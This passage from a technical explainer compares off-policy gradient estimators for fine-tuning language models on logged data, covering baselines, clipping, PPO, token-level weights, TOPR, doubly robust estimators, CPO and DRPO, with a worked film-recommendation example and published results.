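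In practice the baseline must be estimated, and developers of language models often do this by sampling $N$ responses to each request and averaging their rewards. Song and colleagues show that including a response's own reward in that average only multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/N$. A worse problem is that the update vanishes when all $N$ responses earn the same reward. If each response is correct with probability 0.95, all responses in a group of eight are correct about two thirds of the time. When Song and colleagues trained on revised answers, most revisions could be correct while the first attempts still failed. They therefore subtracted the average reward of the first attempts, so that the update would continue until those succeeded too.

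### Self-normalised weights

The weights average 1 in expectation but not in any particular log. Self-normalisation divides by their actual sum:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad
\nabla_\theta\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\psi_\theta(x_i,a_i)\,(r_i-\hat V_{\text{SN}})}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Differentiating the self-normalised estimate with the quotient rule gives a gradient in which the estimated value of the policy acts as a baseline. On a long log from the example, the variance of this gradient for C's logit is about 0.59 per row, slightly less than with a fixed baseline of 0.76. Self-normalisation also reduces the variance of the estimate of the policy's value from 32.1 to 4.1.

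A ratio of two averages is biased in a finite log, which Gupta and colleagues consider a clear disadvantage for evaluation. The bias shrinks quickly as the log grows. For C's gradient it is roughly $-1.1/n$, so with 1,000 rows the bias is about −0.001, while the standard error is 0.024.

Self-normalisation also helps when C, the best prompt, never appears in the log. Plain importance sampling then lowers C's probability, but the self-normalised gradient for C is zero, because A and B have the same score and their weighted deviations from their own average cancel. This is equivalent to assuming that an unseen prompt earns the average reward of the others. Self-normalisation also keeps the estimated value within the range of the observed rewards, so the estimated click rate of a policy that has memorised the log can reach 100 per cent but not 200.

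The ratio does not split into a sum over rows, so it is awkward to train on small batches. Gupta and colleagues describe a solution called BanditNet, by Thorsten Joachims and colleagues. BanditNet relies on the fact that the policy that maximises $\hat V_{\text{SN}}$ also maximises the plain estimate with rewards $r-\lambda$, for some constant $\lambda$, which makes self-normalisation a way of choosing a baseline. The analyst finds $\lambda$ by trying several values.

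### Clipping large weights

Clipping, or truncation, replaces each weight by $\min(w,c)$. Its bias is

$$-\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid x)-\pi_0(a\mid x)\min(w,c)\big)\,\psi_\theta(x,a)\,\big(q(x,a)-b\big)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the part of an action's target probability that clipping removes, and the estimator in effect assigns the baseline reward to this part. With $c=10$, the estimator weights C as if the target policy chose it 10 per cent of the time instead of 60.

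| Weights | Baseline | Expected gradient for C | Variance per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0.084 | 5.28 |
| Full | 0.76 | 0.084 | 0.67 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0 | −0.096 | 0.24 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.062 |
| Rejected above 10 | 0.76 | 0.050 | 0.045 |

Without a baseline, clipping gives the wrong sign, because it treats five sixths of C's probability as if it earned nothing. With the baseline the bias is only −0.028, and clipping has a lower mean squared error than full weights when

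$$n<\frac{0.672-0.062}{0.028^2}\approx780.$$

Even without a baseline, clipped weights give a lower mean squared error than unclipped weights in logs of up to about 155 rows, although on average the clipped weights move training in the wrong direction.

PPO clips the objective rather than the weight. It maximises the average of

$$\min\big(w\,(r-b),\;\text{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,(r-b)\big),$$

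with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. The gradient of a row is zero if the reward is above the baseline and the ratio already exceeds 1.2, or if the reward is below it and the ratio is already under 0.8. This rule stops a policy from moving too far on one batch of recent samples. On the film service's old log it would do harm. Every clicked C would drop out, since C's ratio is 60, while every unclicked C would keep its full weight. The expected gradient for C would be 0.004 instead of 0.084.

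A variant called decoupled PPO uses one ratio to correct for the system that wrote the data and another to limit the size of the step. The second ratio is measured from a recent copy of the policy, so it starts at 1 however old the data is. In *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source training library, Li attributes the method to 2021 work by Jacob Hilton, Karl Cobbe and John Schulman.

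### Token-level weights and rejection

Many training systems avoid the product of ratios over a whole response by giving each token only its own ratio:

$$\hat g_{\text{tok}}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_t\min(\rho_{i,t},c)\,\psi_{i,t}\,(r_i-b),$$

where $\psi_{i,t}$ is the score of token $t$. The variance then grows far more slowly with length. But a token's own ratio corrects only for the choice of that token. The rest of the text remains as the old system wrote it.

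Suppose a description with opening O earns a click if and only if it has ending E, while any other opening earns a click half the time. The old system followed O with E in 10 per cent of cases, and the target policy does so in 90 per cent. The expected reward of O is 0.9 under the target policy, but token-level weighting estimates it at 0.1, below the 0.5 for other openings, so the gradient makes O less likely.

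According to Li, the bias is of order $T^2\Delta$ for $T$ tokens, where $\Delta$ is the largest divergence between the two policies at any token. With 500 tokens, this guarantee is useful only if the policies are nearly identical. Song and colleagues view token-level objectives as a first-order approximation that replaces the product of the ratios with 1 plus the sum of their logarithms. The approximation requires that sum to be small, but it averaged 142 in their data.

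Rejection, also called masking, discards a sample whose weight exceeds $c$. In the example, it removes every row with C, which leaves the same blind spot as a log that never contained C. Li recommends rejection over clipping when samples with extreme weights are probably worthless, such as corrupted text, but in the film log those samples are the most informative rows.

Some systems reject responses based on the geometric mean of the token ratios, $\big(\prod_t\rho_t\big)^{1/T}$, because a threshold on the product treats long and short responses differently. Li gives typical bounds of 0.999 and 1.001, which suit two nearly identical models. If the sampling policy gave two words equal probability at each of 500 tokens and the target policy favored one of them by 55 to 45, these bounds would discard about nine responses in ten. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with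 a one-sided version, which discards a response only if it fails a geometric-mean threshold and also has a below-baseline reward.

### Updates with no weights

An analyst can also set every weight to 1:

$$\hat g_{0}=\frac1n\sum_i\psi_\theta(x_i,a_i)\,(r_i-b).$$

With $b=0$ and non-negative rewards, this is reward-weighted fine-tuning. The model learns to reproduce the logged responses, and those with higher rewards count more. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, justify it with the inequality $u\ge1+\log u$. Setting $u=w$, multiplying by the reward and averaging over the log gives

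$$V(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w\,r]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[r\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

The gradient of the right-hand side is the expected unweighted update. The two sides are equal when the target policy is the logging policy, so any policy that raises the right-hand side above its starting value is an improvement. The bound becomes loose as the target policy moves away from the logging policy. For example, the inequality replaces C's weight of 60 with 5.1. Mukherjee and colleagues also subtract each context's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation to lower the variance, but this makes some rewards negative, so the inequality no longer guarantees an improvement.

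The next table shows where training ends on an unlimited log from the film service, with all three logits free to move.

| Update | Final share of C | Final click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 100% | 0.90 |
| Clipped at 10, no baseline | 15% | 0.65 |
| Clipped at 10, baseline equal to the policy's current click rate | 100% | 0.90 |
| No weights, no baseline | 1.8% | 0.52 |
| No weights, baseline 0.5 | 31% | 0.69 |
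| No weights, baseline 0.513 | 0% | 0.60 |

Reward-weighted fine-tuning barely improves on the logging policy's click rate of 0.513, because its final policy is the logging policy with each probability multiplied by the click rate and rescaled. Raising the baseline helps up to a point. When the baseline equals the log's average reward, the expected update for prompt $k$ is $\pi_0(k)(q(k)-0.513)$, regardless of the current policy. The update is larger for B (0.0078) than for C (0.0039) because the log has nine times as many rows with B, so the policy ends up using only B.

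Unweighted updates can still work better in experiments on language models. When Song and colleagues trained on revised answers, dropping the importance weights gave more stable runs and better final results than using full or clipped weights. They concluded that variance mattered more than bias. The bias was probably harmless because answers revised after a critique are usually better than first attempts, and so worth imitating. Logged answers from an old, inferior system don't have this advantage.

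### When is the best policy a resting point?

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which updates leave the optimal policy unchanged once training reaches it. The updates they consider combine a weight for the whole response, a baseline for each request and possibly a KL penalty. They prove that, without the penalty, the weights of such an update must, at the optimum, be proportional to the full importance weights, except for responses whose reward equals the baseline. This exception explains why clipping can succeed in the table when the baseline follows the policy's click rate.

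With the penalty, a second solution needs no weights. Replace each reward by

$$r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

and subtract the average of this quantity over the logged responses to the same request. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the adjusted reward is the same for every response, so every difference from the average is zero and the policy stops moving. In the film example with $\beta=0.1$, the final policy uses C in 32 per cent of cases and has a click rate of 0.64. With $\beta=0.03$ it uses C in 99.9 per cent.

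The position of the KL penalty can affect whether off-policy training reaches the optimum. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small problem with off-policy data. Training reached the optimum when the penalty was inside the reward, but not when an ordinary KL term was added separately to the gradient, as is done in on-policy training.

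This solution still faces the bias-variance trade-off. Cao and colleagues show that the update minimises the variance of the adjusted reward among responses to the same request. This is a least-squares regression of the rewards on $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$, with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of a reward model. Their guarantee requires the set of available policies to contain the optimal one, which corresponds to a well-specified reward model. It also requires the logged data to cover every policy in the set, and the error bound grows with the square root of a coverage term. For a single decision, that term is the mean squared importance weight of the worst-covered policy, so the amount of data needed still depends on the importance weights even though the update does not use them.

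Two further conditions are hard to meet with click logs. The proof assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the text, but some readers may click on a text and others may not. The average also requires several responses to the same request, but a live service usually records only one.

### Negative examples and the baseline's second role

Unweighted updates are most dangerous when rewards fall below the baseline. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) studies rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, lowers the log-probability of incorrect answers, which has no lower limit. This does no harm with fresh samples, because an answer that has become unlikely is no longer sampled. But when the model trains on a fixed log, it keeps receiving updates against the same wrong answers, and these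 eventually damage it.

Their method, TOPR, gives correct answers a weight of 1 and incorrect answers a clipped importance weight:

$$\hat g_{\text{TOPR}}=\frac1n\Big[\sum_{r_i>0}r_i\,\psi_i+\sum_{r_i<0}\min(w_i,1)\,r_i\,\psi_i\Big].$$

As a wrong answer becomes unlikely, its weight approaches zero, so training lowers its probability less and less. Correct answers keep a full weight, so the model can still learn one that it currently gives a low probability.

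One experiment compared TOPR with other methods by training the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It used 16 sampled solutions for each of 7,473 questions and a single pass over the data. Unweighted REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs lacked a readable answer. PPO soon stopped improving. DPO did better but fell well short of TOPR. Training only on correct solutions was stable but clearly less accurate than training on both correct and incorrect ones.

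Full importance weights did as well as TOPR's clipped weights under the default settings, which also limit the length of the gradient vector. When Le Roux and colleagues relaxed that limit and raised the share of incorrect solutions to 60 per cent, training with full weights increased the proportion of badly formed solutions from 12 to 31 per cent, while TOPR still improved the model.

Without importance weights, a baseline changes the expected gradient as well as the variance. Lowering it by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,\psi_\theta$ to every row, which raises the probability of every logged response, whatever its reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore describes a lower baseline as a regulariser that makes the model imitate an older version of itself. Cao and colleagues prove that, combined with the KL penalty, the shift acts as pessimism about responses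 the log does not cover. The log then has to cover only the policy one hopes to match, rather than every policy in the set. In their theorem, the shift is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) shift the baseline without using importance weights. They prove that the policy improves when the baseline is no higher than the expected reward, and they conclude from theory, bandit simulations and reasoning tasks that off-policy training should rely more on successes than on failures. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared Asymmetric REINFORCE on stale samples with GRPO, a relative of PPO that uses the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4. But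 Asymmetric REINFORCE scored lower on all three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME, by up to 4.5 points, and higher on the other four benchmarks. These results do not establish a general advantage for the lower baseline.

Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline in TOPR to change how much correct and incorrect solutions count. Accuracy peaked when correct ones made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the effective total. In a dataset that is half correct, this requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the average reward of 0. This seems to conflict with the finding that Asymmetric REINFORCE needs a low baseline, but the two are compatible. TOPR's weights gradually reduce the influence of negative examples, so it is safe to emphasise them. Asymmetric REINFORCE has no such weights and must lower the baseline to limit the damage these examples do.

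Neither method can replace full weights on an old log. With a click coded as 1 and no click as −1, TOPR's final policy for the film service uses C in about 8 per cent of cases and has a click rate of 0.55. Le Roux and colleagues avoid this limit by repeating the procedure, using each new policy to generate the next dataset.

### Stale samples and old logs

Most experiments with these methods use samples that are only slightly out of date. In asynchronous training, some processors generate responses while others update the model, so each response comes from a version a few updates old. A program checks the answers, and new responses arrive continually.

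Even this mild mismatch can make training collapse. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with responses up to 12 updates old. They tried clipping and rejection with token-level, whole-response and geometric-mean ratios, at thresholds of 2 and 8. None of these reliably prevented a collapse, and a small KL penalty did not prevent it either. Clipping whole-response weights at 8 delayed the collapse longest, while rejecting whole responses could discard almost an entire batch. They deliberately made the test harsh by running it on processors known to enlarge the numerical differences between generation and training.

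Before each collapse, the effective sample size fell sharply. Huang and colleagues therefore combined clipping at 8 with the baseline $b^*$ and multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size as a fraction of the batch, relative to its on-policy level. They compared this with synchronous training, which waits for fresh responses, on a seven-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Lag in updates | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, asynchronous | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, asynchronous |
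|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 (with tools) | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

Training stayed stable with a lag of up to 128 updates. Each component helped on its own, and combining them worked best. Using a learning rate ten times lower also improved stability, but the model learned more slowly and was less accurate at the end.

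The baseline also works on old logs, because it adds no bias however far apart the policies are, provided the log has full support and correct probabilities. Self-normalisation works on them too if the log is long enough. The learning-rate rule is riskier. In 100-row batches from the film example, the effective sample size is highest when C is missing, so the rule would take steps about three and a half times as large on those uninformative batches as on batches with a single C.

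Clipping also does more harm on an old log, because the data never changes. In asynchronous training, clipping C's weight only slows the rise in C's probability. The next batch comes from a policy that uses C more often, so C's weight returns to near 1. In the old log, C stays at ten rows in a thousand, and clipping understates C at every later step.

The clipping thresholds from the asynchronous experiments would remove most of the correction if applied to whole responses. For a 500-token response with a preference of 55 to 45 at each token, clipping at 8 retains about 60 per cent of the target policy's probability. With a preference of 61 to 39, it retains about 3 per cent, and the estimator in effect assigns the baseline reward to the other 97 per cent.

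## What is gained by combining the two estimators?

A constant baseline removes most of importance sampling's variance in the three-prompt example and adds no bias. A reward model could remove more, because it makes a separate prediction for each prompt and visitor. But subtracting predictions that differ between prompts changes the expected gradient, so the analyst has to add their effect back. The doubly robust estimator does this with the regression estimate:

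$$\hat g_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x_i)\,\psi_\theta(x_i,a)\,\hat q(x_i,a)\;+\;w_i\,\psi_\theta(x_i,a_i)\,\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term of the combined estimator is the regression estimate, and the second is an importance-weighted correction for the reward model's errors on the logged rows. If the model predicts zero everywhere, only importance sampling remains. If it predicts the same number everywhere, the first term vanishes and the result is importance sampling with a baseline, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

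Dudík and colleagues introduced the method to policy learning in 2011, using a formula that Cassel and colleagues had proposed for regression in 1976. Their version estimates a policy's value. Differentiating this estimate with respect to $\theta$ gives the gradient above, provided the reward model does not depend on $\theta$.

### A bias that is a product of two errors

Suppose the analyst uses recorded logging probabilities $\hat\pi_0$, which may be wrong, and a reward model fitted to other data. Under full support, the correction then has the expected value

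$$\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\psi_\theta(x,a)\,\big(q(x,a)-\hat q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

Adding the regression term and subtracting the true gradient leaves

$$\text{bias}(\hat g_{\text{DR}})=\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\psi_\theta(x,a)\Big(\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)}-1\Big)\big(q(x,a)-\hat q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

The first bracket is zero for every action if the recorded probabilities are right, and the second is zero if the reward model is right. One correct input is therefore enough to remove the bias, however wrong the other is, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust.

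When both inputs are wrong, the combination can still do better than either estimator alone. For example, suppose the reward model is right about A and B but predicts 0.5 for C, and the log records C's probability as 0.02 instead of 0.01. Regression puts C's gradient at −0.012 and importance sampling puts it at −0.024, so both have the wrong sign. For the doubly robust estimator, C's first bracket is −0.5 and its second is 0.4, which gives a bias of $0.6\times0.4\times(-0.5)\times0.4=-0.048$. The expected gradient is 0.036, less than half the true value of 0.084, but training would move in the right direction.

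The product can also exceed the reward model's error. If the logged probability of C is 0.002, its weight is five times too large and the bias is $0.6\times0.4\times4\times0.4=0.384$, four times the bias of regression alone. For any one action, the correction reduces the bias only if the logged probability is more than half the true probability.

It is hard to estimate the importance weight of a whole response accurately, because a 1 per cent error in the same direction at each of 500 tokens changes the weight by a factor of 145. If the error makes the weights too small, the correction almost disappears and the regression estimate remains. If it makes them too large, it multiplies the reward model's errors by 144.

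The log also cannot correct the reward model for actions that the logging policy never takes. Such an action has $\pi_0=0$, so its first bracket is −1 and the model's whole error remains. If the film service had never used C, the expected gradient for C would be −0.012 with this reward model, compared with −0.132 for importance sampling.

### The variance in the three-prompt example

With correct logging probabilities, the expected gradient for C's logit is 0.084 whatever the reward model predicts, and only the variance differs. The example has a single context, so the regression term is a constant, which we can call $g_{\text{reg}}$. All the variance comes from the correction. Let $m_A$, $m_B$ and $m_C$ be the mean squared differences between click and prediction for the three prompts. The variance per row is then

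$$0.016\,m_A+0.16\,m_B+5.76\,m_C-(0.084-g_{\text{reg}})^2.$$

With the model that predicts 0.5 for C, the combined estimator's variance is $0.016(0.25)+0.16(0.24)+5.76(0.25)-0.096^2\approx1.47$, compared with 5.28 for importance sampling alone. A perfect model lowers $m_C$ to 0.09, which is the variance of the clicks themselves, and lowers the combined estimator's variance to 0.56.

| Predictions for A, B, C | Regression alone | Doubly robust: variance per row | Standard error, 1,000 rows |
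|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (importance sampling) | 0 | 5.28 | 0.073 |
| 0.51, 0.55, 0.47 (unweighted line) | −0.015 | 1.63 | 0.040 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 (0.4 too low everywhere) | 0.084 | 1.51 | 0.039 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 (wrong only on C) | −0.012 | 1.47 | 0.038 |
| 0.76 for all (constant baseline) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.026 |
| 0.69, 0.51, 0.87 (weighted line) | 0.065 | 0.57 | 0.024 |
| 0.89 for all (best constant) | 0 | 0.57 | 0.024 |
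| 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 (perfect) | 0.084 | 0.56 | 0.024 |

Even with the bad reward model, the combined estimator is clearly better than importance sampling alone. With 1,000 rows, its estimate has the wrong sign in about 1 per cent of logs, compared with 12 per cent for importance sampling. Regression with the same model has a lower mean squared error than the combined estimator only in logs of fewer than about 160 rows, whereas it has a lower error than plain importance sampling in logs of fewer than 573.

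A constant prediction of 0.76 gives lower variance than the bad model, even though it ignores all differences between prompts. Nearly all the variance comes from rows with C, and 0.76 is closer to C's click rate than the bad model's 0.5. The double robustness guarantee covers only bias, so a doubly robust estimator can still have high variance.

The two lines in the table show results for the superlatives model from the section on reward models, fitted to an unlimited log first without importance weights and then with them. Weighted fitting reduces the doubly robust variance from 1.63 to 0.57, because it uses the model's limited flexibility where the weights are large. On a real log with ten rows of C, the weighted fit would be noisy too.

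The correction makes the estimate worse for the model that is 0.4 too low everywhere. Regression with that model is already exact, so the correction only adds a variance of 1.51. An analyst who does not know that the errors are constant would still be wise to accept the added variance.

The example also exaggerates the benefit of these methods because C's click rate is so high. For a prompt with click rate $q$, the mean squared reward is $q$, and the randomness of the clicks accounts for $q(1-q)$ of it. A perfect prediction therefore removes a share $q$ of the prompt's contribution to the variance, and no reward model or baseline can remove more. This share is 90 per cent for C, but only 1 per cent for a prompt that one visitor in a hundred clicks.

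A short log may lack the data the correction needs. C is missing from 37 per cent of the 100-row logs, and in those the doubly robust estimate with the bad model averages −0.012, the same as the regression estimate.

In experiments on value estimation, the gain depended on the reward model. In the classification tests of Dudík and colleagues, a linear model that was too biased to use alone still lowered the error when they combined it with importance weights. Gupta and colleagues, however, found that the best constant baseline had a lower mean squared error than the doubly robust estimator in all their simulated settings. On logs from the fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, their average relative error was 0.108 with the constant and 0.114 with the doubly robust estimator, a difference much smaller than the standard deviations of nearly 0.04.

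### How low can the variance go?

In *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients*, Kallus and Uehara (2020) derive the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator of an off-policy gradient can achieve on a large log. For a single decision, the estimator that achieves it is the doubly robust gradient with the true $q$ in place of $\hat q$. As far as they knew, nobody had used it for gradients of this kind.

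Let $\sigma^2(x,a)$ be the variance of the reward for an action, and $g(x)$ the true gradient for one context. Summed over parameters, the minimum is

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[w^2\,\lVert\psi_\theta\rVert^2\,\sigma^2\big]+\text{Var}_x\big(g(x)\big)\Big).$$

In the three-prompt example, the second term is zero and the first is 0.56 for C's logit. The perfect reward model therefore achieves the lowest possible variance, and the best constant almost does. The table of observed click rates from the earlier comparison also reaches this minimum in large logs, and its standard error with 1,000 rows was also 0.024.

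The theorem sets this limit only for "regular" estimators, whose error distribution in large samples does not change when the true click rates shift very slightly. Regression with a fixed model is not regular, because it gives the same answer whatever the click rates are. Its variance in the example can therefore be zero, which is below the limit, but its answer is correct only by chance.

In practice, the analyst has to learn $q$ from data. Kallus and Uehara use cross-fitting, which divides the log into parts, fits the models on one part, computes the gradient on the others, repeats this for each part, and averages the results. This matters for large neural networks because a network that has memorised the log makes no errors on it. If the correction were computed on the same rows, it would be zero and the estimator would reduce to regression.

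The estimated reward model and logging probabilities can be fairly inaccurate without affecting the result in large samples, as long as both errors shrink and their product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. For example, each error can shrink slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which flexible machine-learning methods can often achieve. If the logging probabilities are known, the reward model only needs to converge to the truth, however slowly.

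For long texts, even the lower limit on variance is high. It includes a term that multiplies the squared importance weight by the variance of readers' reactions to the same text, and a perfect reward model does not shrink the weights. The term disappears only if the reward is a fixed function of the text, as with an automatic checker, and then there is little need for logged data. Weights for groups of similar sentences vary less, but a doubly robust estimator that uses them is hard to build.

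Kallus and Uehara also study decisions with many steps. They conclude that the minimum error grows exponentially with the number of steps when each step can depend on the whole history, as it does in text. This is right if the reward noise never becomes negligible, because the error is then at least proportional to the mean of the squared product of the ratios. However, the lower bound they state does not show it. That bound is proportional to $C^{2H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps after the first and $C$ is a number that no single ratio falls below. The ratios average 1 under the logging policy, so $C$ cannot exceed 1 and the bound cannot grow with $H$.

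In Markov problems, where the current state contains everything relevant about the past, the error scales only as $H^4/n$. The estimator replaces the product of ratios with the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. In a simulated control problem with 50 steps, it had a lower error than two standard gradient estimators. This does not help with text, because the state has to include all earlier tokens, which makes the ratio for each state the same product of ratios as before.

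### A perfect model does not prevent memorising

These results describe the error of the gradient at one fixed policy. During training, a flexible policy can still fit the noise in the correction. Suppose again that the film service can tell its visitors apart, that they all have the same tastes, and that its reward model is perfect. For a visitor who saw A and clicked, the doubly robust estimate is $0.5+0.5/0.9=1.06$ for A and 0.9 for C, so the policy that maximizes the objective shows A to that visitor again. It shows C to a visitor who saw A and did not click.

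This policy has an estimated click rate of 128 per cent across all visitors, but its true rate is 70 per cent. A policy based on the same reward model without the correction would choose C for everyone and have a click rate of 90 per cent. The correction helps when the reward model's errors are larger than the noise the correction adds, and here the model has no errors.

### Texts with ratings: CPO and DR-CPO

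Lin and colleagues applied both ideas to fine-tuning language models on texts with numerical ratings. Their causal preference optimisation (CPO) maximises the importance-weighted rating, with the whole text $y$ as the action and no separate context:

$$\hat V_{\text{CPO}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_0(y_i)}\,r_i.$$

The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a reward model:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR-CPO}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_0(y_i)}\big(r_i-\hat q(y_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y_j)}{\pi_f(\tilde y_j)}\,\hat q(\tilde y_j).$$

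The texts $\tilde y_j$ in the second sum come from a fixed language model $\pi_f$. This avoids generating new texts at every training step, but the sum needs its own importance weights. The design is attractive because the reward model can learn from a large collection of ordinary ratings, even confounded ones, while a smaller set of randomly assigned texts corrects its errors.

Their variance formula shows when the reward model helps. Writing $w$ for the weights in the first sum and $w_f$ for those in the second, $n$ times the reduction in variance is

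$$\text{Var}(w\,q)-\text{Var}\big(w\,(q-\hat q)\big)-\frac nm\,\text{Var}(w_f\,\hat q).$$

The model's weighted errors must vary less than the weighted rewards, and the generated sample must be large enough to keep the last term small. The formula compares the model with a prediction of zero, so a well-chosen constant can meet the first condition, although Lin and colleagues describe it as predicting better than a constant.

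The experiments used Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and trained only a small set of added parameters. The Hate Speech dataset contains Reddit and Gab comments that annotators had labelled as hateful or not. The Hong Kong dataset comes from a randomised experiment in which people read texts combining short passages about the 2019–2020 democracy protests, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 then compared the trained methods' completions of 2,000 prompts. The table gives win rates with 95 per cent confidence intervals. "Regression only" means training on the reward model's predictions without the correction.

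| Comparison | Hate Speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% (49.6–54.0) | 44.1% (41.9–46.3) |
| DR-CPO against regression only | 56.0% (53.8–58.2) | 48.2% (46.0–50.4) |
| DR-CPO against the fine-tuned starting model | 52.4% (50.2–54.6) | 47.7% (45.5–49.9) |
| CPO against regression only | 53.8% (51.6–56.0) | 54.2% (52.0–56.4) |
| CPO against the fine-tuned starting model | 51.7% (49.5–53.9) | 52.8% (50.6–55.0) |

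On Hate Speech, the combination beat plain weighting, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. On Hong Kong, plain weighting did better, and DR-CPO lost even to the model it was trained from. All the effects are small, and the judgements are noisy. In a check on 200 Hong Kong pairs, GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was even lower, at 0.17.

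Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the reward model. Language models predicted the Hong Kong ratings poorly, so the researchers instead used a linear regression on word categories, whose predictions may have added more noise than they removed. The second sum may also have contributed, because its texts came from a general pre-trained model, while the target policy had been fine-tuned on speeches about Hong Kong. Most of those texts would be very unlikely under the target policy, which makes the weights extremely uneven.

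The guarantee that the estimate is unbiased does not strictly cover these experiments either, because it requires known logging probabilities. Lin and colleagues instead estimated them with a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2, which worked better in practice. The known probabilities would also have been awkward to use, because the texts were randomly assigned from a fixed collection. Any text outside that collection has a probability of zero, so the logged data lack support for anything new that a language model writes.

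In a further test, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every Hong Kong rating before fitting the reward model, so that 60 became −60, but kept the true ratings for the weighted term. They then compared each method's result with that of the same method trained on correct ratings throughout. Regression did worse with the reversed ratings, as the version trained on correct ratings won 54.6 per cent of 600 comparisons. For DR-CPO, the version trained on correct ratings won only 45.6 per cent, so the reversed ratings seemed to improve the result.

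The test supports the claim that the correction protects against a bad reward model, but double robustness does not explain an improvement. The improvement may occur because subtracting a reversed prediction roughly doubles the reward in the weighted term. This makes the method more like CPO, which did better on this dataset.

### Pairwise preferences: DRPO

Most preference data consist of comparisons instead of ratings. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the estimator to them. Each row contains a request $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the logging policy, and a label $z$, which is 1 if the annotator preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise the probability that an annotator prefers a response from the target policy to one from the logging policy. Let $\hat h(y,y')$ be a model's estimate of the probability that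 $y$ beats $y'$. One row contributes

$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat h(y,y_k)\big]+\frac12\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\Big)\big(z-\hat h(y_1,y_2)\big).$$

The first part uses the model's predictions to compare new responses with both logged ones. The second part corrects errors in those predictions. If $y_1$ won more often than predicted, the correction raises the probability of $y_1$ and lowers that of $y_2$.

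Each response has its own weight here, whereas the method of Ackermann and colleagues multiplies the two weights. For a pair of B and C in the film example, the weights are 2.22 and 60 instead of their product, 133.

The estimator also does not need the usual Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a single reward and that the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other. Real preferences can violate these assumptions, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

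Xu and colleagues prove upper limits on the reward that training loses compared with the best available policy. They do this for their method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), and for PPO and DPO, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Let $e_r$ be the reward model's root mean squared error, $e_\pi$ the relative error in the logging probabilities, $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty, and $v$ a measure of the policy's flexibility. Up to constants, the limits are:

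| Method | Limit on the lost reward |
|---|---|
| PPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+v/n+e_r$ |
| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta}+\beta^{-1}\sqrt{v/n}+e_\pi$ |
| DRPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+v/n+e_\pi\,e_r$ |

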